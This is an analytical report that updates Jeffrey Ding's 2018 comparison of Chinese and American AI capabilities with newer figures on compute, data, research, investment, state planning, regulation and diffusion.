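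Companies also generate their own training data. A model attempts a mathematical problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model further on the results. This takes a lot of compute, so a country short of chips will also be short of this kind of data, a link few people would have expected in 2018.

Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names it as one of three things that kept Chinese laboratories close to American ones. The other two are smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented outside China. If he is right, some of the most valuable training data has gone from the United States to China, even though China has more phone users.

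By 2019, Ding had come to doubt the common comparison of data to oil, which treats data as a single substance and assumes that whoever has the most will win. The kind of data matters, as health records show. Graylin and colleagues describe a Chinese company with free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year, which no American or European company can match. That access could be a large advantage in medicine without being any help in programming.

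Chinese companies have struggled to put a value on their data. Since January 2024 they have been able to list it as an asset in their accounts. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, an issue of Ding's own newsletter, cites a survey that found only 199 listed companies, about 2 percent of the total, did so that year. Together they valued their data at $309 million.

### Research

Ding thought that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the best algorithms from anywhere, but that they mostly applied existing technology instead of inventing new kinds. China produced 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3 percent, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a newsletter summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Chinese papers received 20.6 percent of citations and American papers 12.6 percent. The number of Chinese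 papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

The average American paper still gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Each country's share of citations divided by its share of papers is 1.73 for the United States and 1.16 for China. The gap between quantity and influence is wider for patents. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but American patents receive more than half of the citations in later patents. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) notes that Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of their patents abroad.

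Conference papers are closer to what Ding measured. At a selection of major AI conferences in 2024, the United States had 788 papers on "responsible AI", which covers subjects such as bias and safety, and China had 322. In 2025, China had 812 and the United States had 394. Such a large reversal in one year is a reason for caution about using a single conference season as a proxy, as Ding did with AAAI in 2015.

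The American lead in talent is also less secure. CIW reports that the United States still attracts the most talent, but that the number of AI researchers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017. In a count by *The Economist*, reproduced by MUFG, the United States and China have far more leading researchers at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, than any other country.

The company DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample to Ding's claim about fundamental innovation. In 2024 it published multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. It also published a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation because it compares a model's answers to the same question with one another instead of training a second network to judge them. DeepSeek used this form of reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons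 through problems step by step. In February 2025 R1 came within 0.4 percent of the leading American model.

These are original inventions in how models work. But DeepSeek built them on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and OpenAI released a reasoning model several months before R1. Ding's description was fair for 2018 but is now too harsh. China's best laboratories contribute to the basic technology, though they have yet to start a new approach as important as the transformer or reasoning models.

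### Companies and capital

China has fallen furthest behind in investment. In 2017, Chinese startups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI startups, and American startups received 38 percent. In 2025, according to CIW, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China.

Chinese investment in 2025 was nearly five times what Ding recorded for the whole of 2012 to 2016, but American investment grew much faster. China's 48 percent share in 2017 seems to have been exceptional.

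State money makes the comparison harder because it doesn't count as private investment. Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's 2025 figure would reduce the American lead from 23:1 to about 14:1. The yearly amount is probably higher now. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* mentions a new national venture fund of about $138 billion, although it also covers chips, quantum computing and other technologies.

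Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Including this spending would not improve China's position relative to the US much.

Ding warned that speculative investment could lead to a cycle of boom and bust, and there have been several small ones. In early 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments bought "all-in-one machines", servers with a DeepSeek model already installed. Many buyers lacked the skills to maintain them, and sales dried up within four months. Companies that leased out compute exaggerated their business to raise their share prices, and some took on a fifth of a project but reported all of its revenue. Graylin and colleagues counted more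 than 100 AI models on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and far fewer a year later. New Chinese makers of graphics processors could still sell shares to the public, however, so the warning has come true for particular products but not for the whole industry.

Ding wanted revenue or other evidence firmer than investment. Epoch AI now estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Graylin and colleagues found that chatbots and other text services bring in little money in China, and that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

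### The index with current figures

The table below, calculated for this report, applies Ding's formula to newer figures. Most of the proxies differ from his, so the change since 2018 does not measure how much either country has improved.

| Driver | Current proxy | China, 2018 | China, now | US, 2018 | US, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AI compute received since 2022 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 46.2 | 72.0 |
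| Data | Mobile users, 2016 (unchanged) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Research | Average of shares of AI papers and citations, 2024 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| Commercial | Private AI investment, 2025 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 95.8 |
| **Index** | | **17.1** | **13.3** | **32.5** | **45.8** |

The investment shares are calculated as if the United States and China were the whole world, so both are too high. Even so, China's score drops from 53 percent of the American score to 29 percent. The commercial driver accounts for all of that drop, as China's scores for hardware and research both rose.

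Other proxies give very different results:

| Change to the current index | China | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 45.8 | 0.29 |
| Hardware: compute owned by each country's companies | 12.1 | 45.3 | 0.27 |
| Hardware: performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | 14.6 | 46.6 | 0.31 |
| Research: keep Ding's 2018 scores | 12.7 | 52.7 | 0.24 |
| Research: notable models released in 2025 | 17.9 | 59.0 | 0.30 |
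| Research: patents granted in 2024 | 27.1 | 46.4 | 0.58 |
| Commercial: give other countries a fifth of investment | 13.1 | 41.0 | 0.32 |
| Commercial: add all guidance fund money since 2000 | 22.5 | 36.7 | 0.61 |
| Drop data | 11.1 | 59.3 | 0.19 |

The ownership row uses 5 percent for China and 70 percent for the United States, where the American figure covers only five companies. The cluster row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 15 percent for China and about 75 percent for the United States. Stanford counted 30 notable models from China and 50 from the United States, and the calculation again treats the two countries' combined total as the world total.

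The row for guidance funds is deliberately biased in China's favor, because it counts 24 years of Chinese state money as though the funds had spent it all in 2025. China still scores well below the United States. If research is also measured by patents, the two nearly tie, with China at 36 and the United States at 37. That result requires using the available proxy most favorable to China for two of the four drivers.

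### Small gaps between models, large gaps in compute

Chinese models are much closer in quality to American ones than an index of inputs would suggest. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. CIW reports the gap as 2.7 percent, but that percentage is not meaningful because Arena's scale, like the Stanford tool's, has an arbitrary zero.

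Chinese companies have since released stronger models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. By early December it led the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights. The company claims that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Estimates of the remaining gap are usually in months. Brookings estimates "several months or more", and Parekh estimates nine months, up from a range of three to six months.

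This is surprising given how much less compute China has. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, China would need about 20 months to reach the present American level. If model quality depended only on compute, Chinese models would be roughly 20 months behind American ones.

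Part of the answer is that no country trains a model with all its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute, while Google has about 15 percent and does not use all of it for AI. American laboratories compete with one another for chips, so the national lead overstates the lead of any one laboratory. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese compute is also divided. DeepSeek has barely 1 percent of the world total, so OpenAI has at least five times as much. China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project, but there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

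It also takes fewer resources to follow than to lead. A laboratory that already knows which methods work can skip the failed experiments, and it can distil a competitor's model. As an example of how much good methods matter, Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of China's effective compute is also outside China. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips accessed through foreign partners. These chips do not count towards China's share.

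Model scores measure the quality of a model's answers but not how many answers a company has the compute to provide. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that total compute mattered more for the economy. A country with seven times the compute can serve more users and run more AI agents, even if each agent is only slightly better. The difference in revenue between Chinese and American companies fits this explanation, although American companies also charge higher prices.

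In November 2026, the US government and American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. These measures are too recent to explain much of the nine-month gap that Parekh reports. The gap should widen considerably in 2027 if Chinese laboratories stayed close mainly by using American chips and model outputs, but not if they did so mainly through better methods.

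## What later policy records show about the state plans, regulation and adoption

By the official count, China reached its 2030 target for the core AI industry, set by the State Council plan at more than RMB 1 trillion, five years early. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said the core industry was worth over RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The target for 2025 was RMB 400 billion, and an earlier minister announced in June 2022 that the industry had reached that value, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022).

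The official figures don't fit together well, however.

| Year | Value, RMB billion | Whose figure | Plan's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | Industry ministry, "core" industry | |
| 2019 | About 263 (implied) | State research institute, "AI industry" | |
| 2020 | 303 | State research institute, "AI industry" | Over 150 |
| 2022 (June) | Over 400 | Industry ministry, "core" industry | |
| 2024 | Over 900 | State research institute, "core" industry | |
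| 2024 | About 700 (implied) | Beijing city government, "core" industry | |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 | Industry ministry, "core" industry | Over 400 |

The low figure for 2019 comes from a vice-minister quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The high figure is calculated from a later Xinhua report, which cited a count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the same ministry, that the AI industry grew 15.1 percent in 2020, to RMB 303.1 billion. China had passed the 2020 target a year early by CAICT's count, but by the ministry's count the core industry would have had to almost triple in one year to reach it.

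By 2022 the ministry seems to have switched to a broader definition. Otherwise, output would have grown nearly eightfold in two and a half years, from RMB 51 billion to RMB 400 billion, while the number of AI companies rose only from about 2,600 to 3,000. The average company's output would have jumped from RMB 20 million to RMB 133 million. Growth from CAICT's figure of RMB 303 billion is much more plausible, at about 20 percent a year.

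The 2024 figures also disagree. CAICT put the core industry above RMB 900 billion, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) gives nearly RMB 350 billion for the capital as half of the national total, which would put that total at nearly RMB 700 billion. Local figures can be even looser. The Xuhui District government in Shanghai reported RMB 45.3 billion from "AI and related" industries in 2020, almost as much as the ministry had reported for the core industry nationwide a year earlier.

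### What counts as core

According to China Daily (2026), applications made up 55 percent of CAICT's RMB 1.2 trillion figure for 2025. The 2016 plan from which Ding took his definition limited core AI to general-purpose technology, which excluded most applications. Subtracting applications leaves about RMB 540 billion, which still exceeds the 2025 target but is only about half of the 2030 target. This calculation is rough because CAICT may count some general-purpose products as applications.

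Chinese statisticians are still working on a definition of the AI industry. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) show that official documents divided the industry differently in 2018, 2021 and 2024. Their proposal leaves most applications for later but includes the manufacture of integrated circuits. They also search companies' descriptions of their main business for 110 keywords, including "blockchain" and "database", and ask government departments to confirm the matches. When they tried the method on one region, they found that revenue had grown 11.6 percent in 2024, compared with the 24 percent that CAICT reported for the country, and that profits had fallen.

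China's core AI industry probably grew faster than planned. The State Council wanted it to grow about 2.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, and CAICT's figures show it roughly quadrupling. The comparison holds only if CAICT defined the industry in about the same way throughout.

It is much harder to say how much of this growth the plan caused. Private companies were already investing heavily before 2017, and ChatGPT set off a boom in many countries that had no such plan. The entry *National New Generation AI Plan* in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies records no evaluation and no known budget.

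The other 2030 target is RMB 10 trillion for AI-related industries, and officials have not said that China reached it early. In March 2026 the head of the planning commission said only that China would pass it by the end of the decade, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026).

### Who was in charge

Ding's claim that the strategy was not monolithic has held up well. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, divide the years since 2017 into four eras:

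- **2017 to early 2020:** the science ministry led, with plenty of money and few rules.
- **2020 to late 2022:** the internet regulator took over, and the government cracked down on technology companies.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025:** ChatGPT and a weak economy persuaded officials to loosen controls, and the planning commission gained influence.
- **Since early 2025:** DeepSeek's success has restored officials' confidence, but the economy is still weak. Singer and Sheehan list the leading agency as "TBD".

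Singer and Sheehan note that the planning commission signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, ahead of five other bodies, and that the order of signatures reflects bureaucratic rank. This is better evidence of rivalry between ministries than Ding had in 2018, when he relied mainly on which agencies a document left out.

They attribute the changes to confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. Leaders tighten control when both are strong and loosen it when both are weak. This fits the first three eras, but it would be easy to find a pair of causes that fits three cases. In the fourth era, one cause favors tighter control and the other favors looser control, so the theory doesn't predict what the government will do.

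The crackdown hit Alibaba, which the science ministry had picked for its "national team" in 2017. Regulators fined the company $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. A government following a single master plan probably wouldn't promote a company and then punish it this way. But the crackdown showed that the central government could overrule the country's strongest companies, a power that readers of Ding's 2018 report could easily have underestimated.

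DeepSeek, a little-known startup connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, was never on the national AI team. Its rise supports Ding's view that companies often led and the state followed. The state became more involved after DeepSeek succeeded. Its founder met President Xi Jinping, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen its investors, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. Members of the national team also succeeded, and Alibaba's models are among China's best.

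Local governments had some freedom, but they mostly used it to pursue national goals. Jiangsu province's AI plan of May 2018 opens by stating that it implements the State Council plan. Liaoning has promised an AI industry worth RMB 100 billion by 2027 in response to a later national initiative. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism" and cites an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Yu's term fits the record better than either central planning or a lack of central direction.

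### Guidance funds

None of the government guidance funds in Ding's 2018 report had yet made a successful exit. Singer and Sheehan found that governments had created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that the 2017 plan steered this existing system towards AI. The funds were also more spread out geographically than private ones, so they could invest in inland regions where private capital was absent. Reaching these regions was an achievement, but it shows little about whether the investments were good.

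The evidence on the state funds' returns is indirect and not encouraging. In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on AI Plus, its programme to spread AI through the whole economy. According to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, the directive treats wasteful investment as a risk and calls for better ways to evaluate and exit state investments. Officials would probably not have asked for this if exits were going well, but the directive doesn't show how many funds have sold a stake at a profit since 2018.

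The state has kept investing even as venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, and state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new projects. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, warn of overcapacity and note that some computing facilities are already underused. China now also has a national AI fund of RMB 60 billion, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025).

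### Privacy, safety and standards

Ding expected stronger privacy protection to erode the advantage that Chinese companies supposedly gained from lax rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for using personal data and allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual revenue. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms pushed platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

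The law restricts the state less than it restricts companies. Government bodies don't need consent to use personal data for their legal duties, and they don't have to notify people if that would interfere with those duties. A planned digital ID system would widen this gap by giving companies less information about their users and the government more. So Ding was right about companies, but the rules did much less to limit the state's use of data. In 2023 Ding said that privacy concerns in China focused more on problems such as bank fraud than on government abuse, although some Chinese academics criticised the state. One of them, Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University, objected to facial recognition in the Beijing metro.

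Ding was right that a discussion of AI safety was emerging in China, but the first binding rules mostly concerned political content. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which they effectively could not do. In June Ding predicted that officials would soften the draft, and they did in July, after Chinese scholars and companies objected.

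Ding also thought censorship might lead companies to build business software instead of public chatbots. This turned out to be mostly wrong. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

Concern about catastrophic risks came later. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but the association itself does not. Sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments around this time, and Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks. Since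 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, but that rule addresses deception rather than catastrophic risk.

Ding's third expectation, that AI might be the first field in which China sets international standards, is still undecided. China released a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. These steps show that China wants to set standards, but they don't show that other countries have adopted them. Kong and Li think rich countries may resist Chinese leadership and poorer ones may worry about becoming dependent on China. In January 2026 CAICT described global competition over AI standards as intensifying.

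Engineers can also set standards through what they choose to use. The United States had a large lead in software tools. In a 2021 survey that Ding cited, only 3 percent of researchers and students in computer vision said they would use Chinese frameworks such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle. China has done better with finished models. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that China had ranked first worldwide for downloads of open-source AI models over the previous year. If foreign developers keep building on those models, China may set some standards without a committee approving them.

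### Invention and diffusion

In 2018, Ding's key test of China's strategy was whether it brought economic benefit. The output targets measure this poorly because they track AI companies' sales, not how much more productive their customers become.

Ding's later work is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and bring their full benefits only when those industries reorganise around them. The country that invents one therefore does not necessarily gain the most from it. Ding's main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He thinks it overtook Britain and Germany by spreading machine tools across its industries, rather than by dominating the new electrical and chemical sectors.

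He thinks China is much better at invention than at diffusion, and cites evidence like the following:

- In 2018, American companies had a cloud computing adoption rate of over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate.
- China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places below the United States.
- In 2020, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had started projects that use data-based predictions to improve their business.
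- About 400 American universities but only 100 Chinese ones had a researcher who had published at a top AI conference. Ding used this as a rough measure of the ability to train ordinary AI engineers.

Cloud computing matters because most companies would access AI through it. Ding blames part of the gap on China's data rules, which made foreign cloud services harder for small businesses to use.

Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), Ding still put Chinese cloud adoption at half the American rate, but gave no year for the figure. His 2023 argument that Chinese companies couldn't use open-source techniques to speed up diffusion has held up poorly, since open models are now one of China's main strengths. Singer and Sheehan point out that these models let local governments build applications without paying to train a model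 from scratch.

The AI Plus directive suggests that Beijing has accepted much of Ding's argument. It covers factories, farms, schools, hospitals and government offices, and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. According to Kong and Li, it calls for AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. They consider applications China's strongest area and cite driverless taxis, factory inspection and medical imaging.

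Li Lecheng said that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least RMB 20 million had adopted AI by the end of 2025, which is some evidence of rapid adoption. But a company that uses one chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its production line might both count as adopters. A year later, an official still gave the figure as "exceeded 30 percent" in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), so it is unclear whether adoption has grown since. The penetration targets have a similar weakness, because sales of new phones with AI features could account for much of the progress towards them.

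Trivium China thinks there is "some truth" in Ding's argument and raises another problem. The government wants large state-owned companies to lead the adoption of AI, but in a 2022 survey only 4.5 percent of their executives said digital transformation was meeting expectations. Trivium is more optimistic about consumers, who already use digital platforms and payments for almost everything.

The disagreement is about whether AI will spread like mobile payments or like industrial software. Mobile payments spread quickly in China because few people had credit cards and nobody needed training. Industrial software spread slowly because companies needed skilled staff and years of experience with older systems. AI probably fits both patterns. A shopkeeper can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a steel mill may need years to digitise its records first. Ding cares most about industrial users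 like the steel mill because he expects larger productivity gains there, but the adoption figures so far contain little information about them.

Ding expects diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity. A reader of his newsletter objected that he doesn't take seriously the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. Ding had already answered this sort of worry with the example of a small team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI. He concluded that a whole economy would need far longer to adjust. The example also supports the objection, because three engineers did reorganise their work around AI. If AI can do much of the work of putting AI into use, the history of electricity is a poor guide and China's shortage of ordinary engineers matters less.

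Ding's 2018 index had no measure of diffusion, so it could not have helped with any of this. If he had added one as a fifth driver and given China half the American score, in line with the cloud figures, China's overall score would still have been slightly more than half the American one. But the cloud figures are adoption rates, and the index used shares of a world total. With twice as many businesses as the United States, China could have had half the American adoption rate and the same share of the world total.
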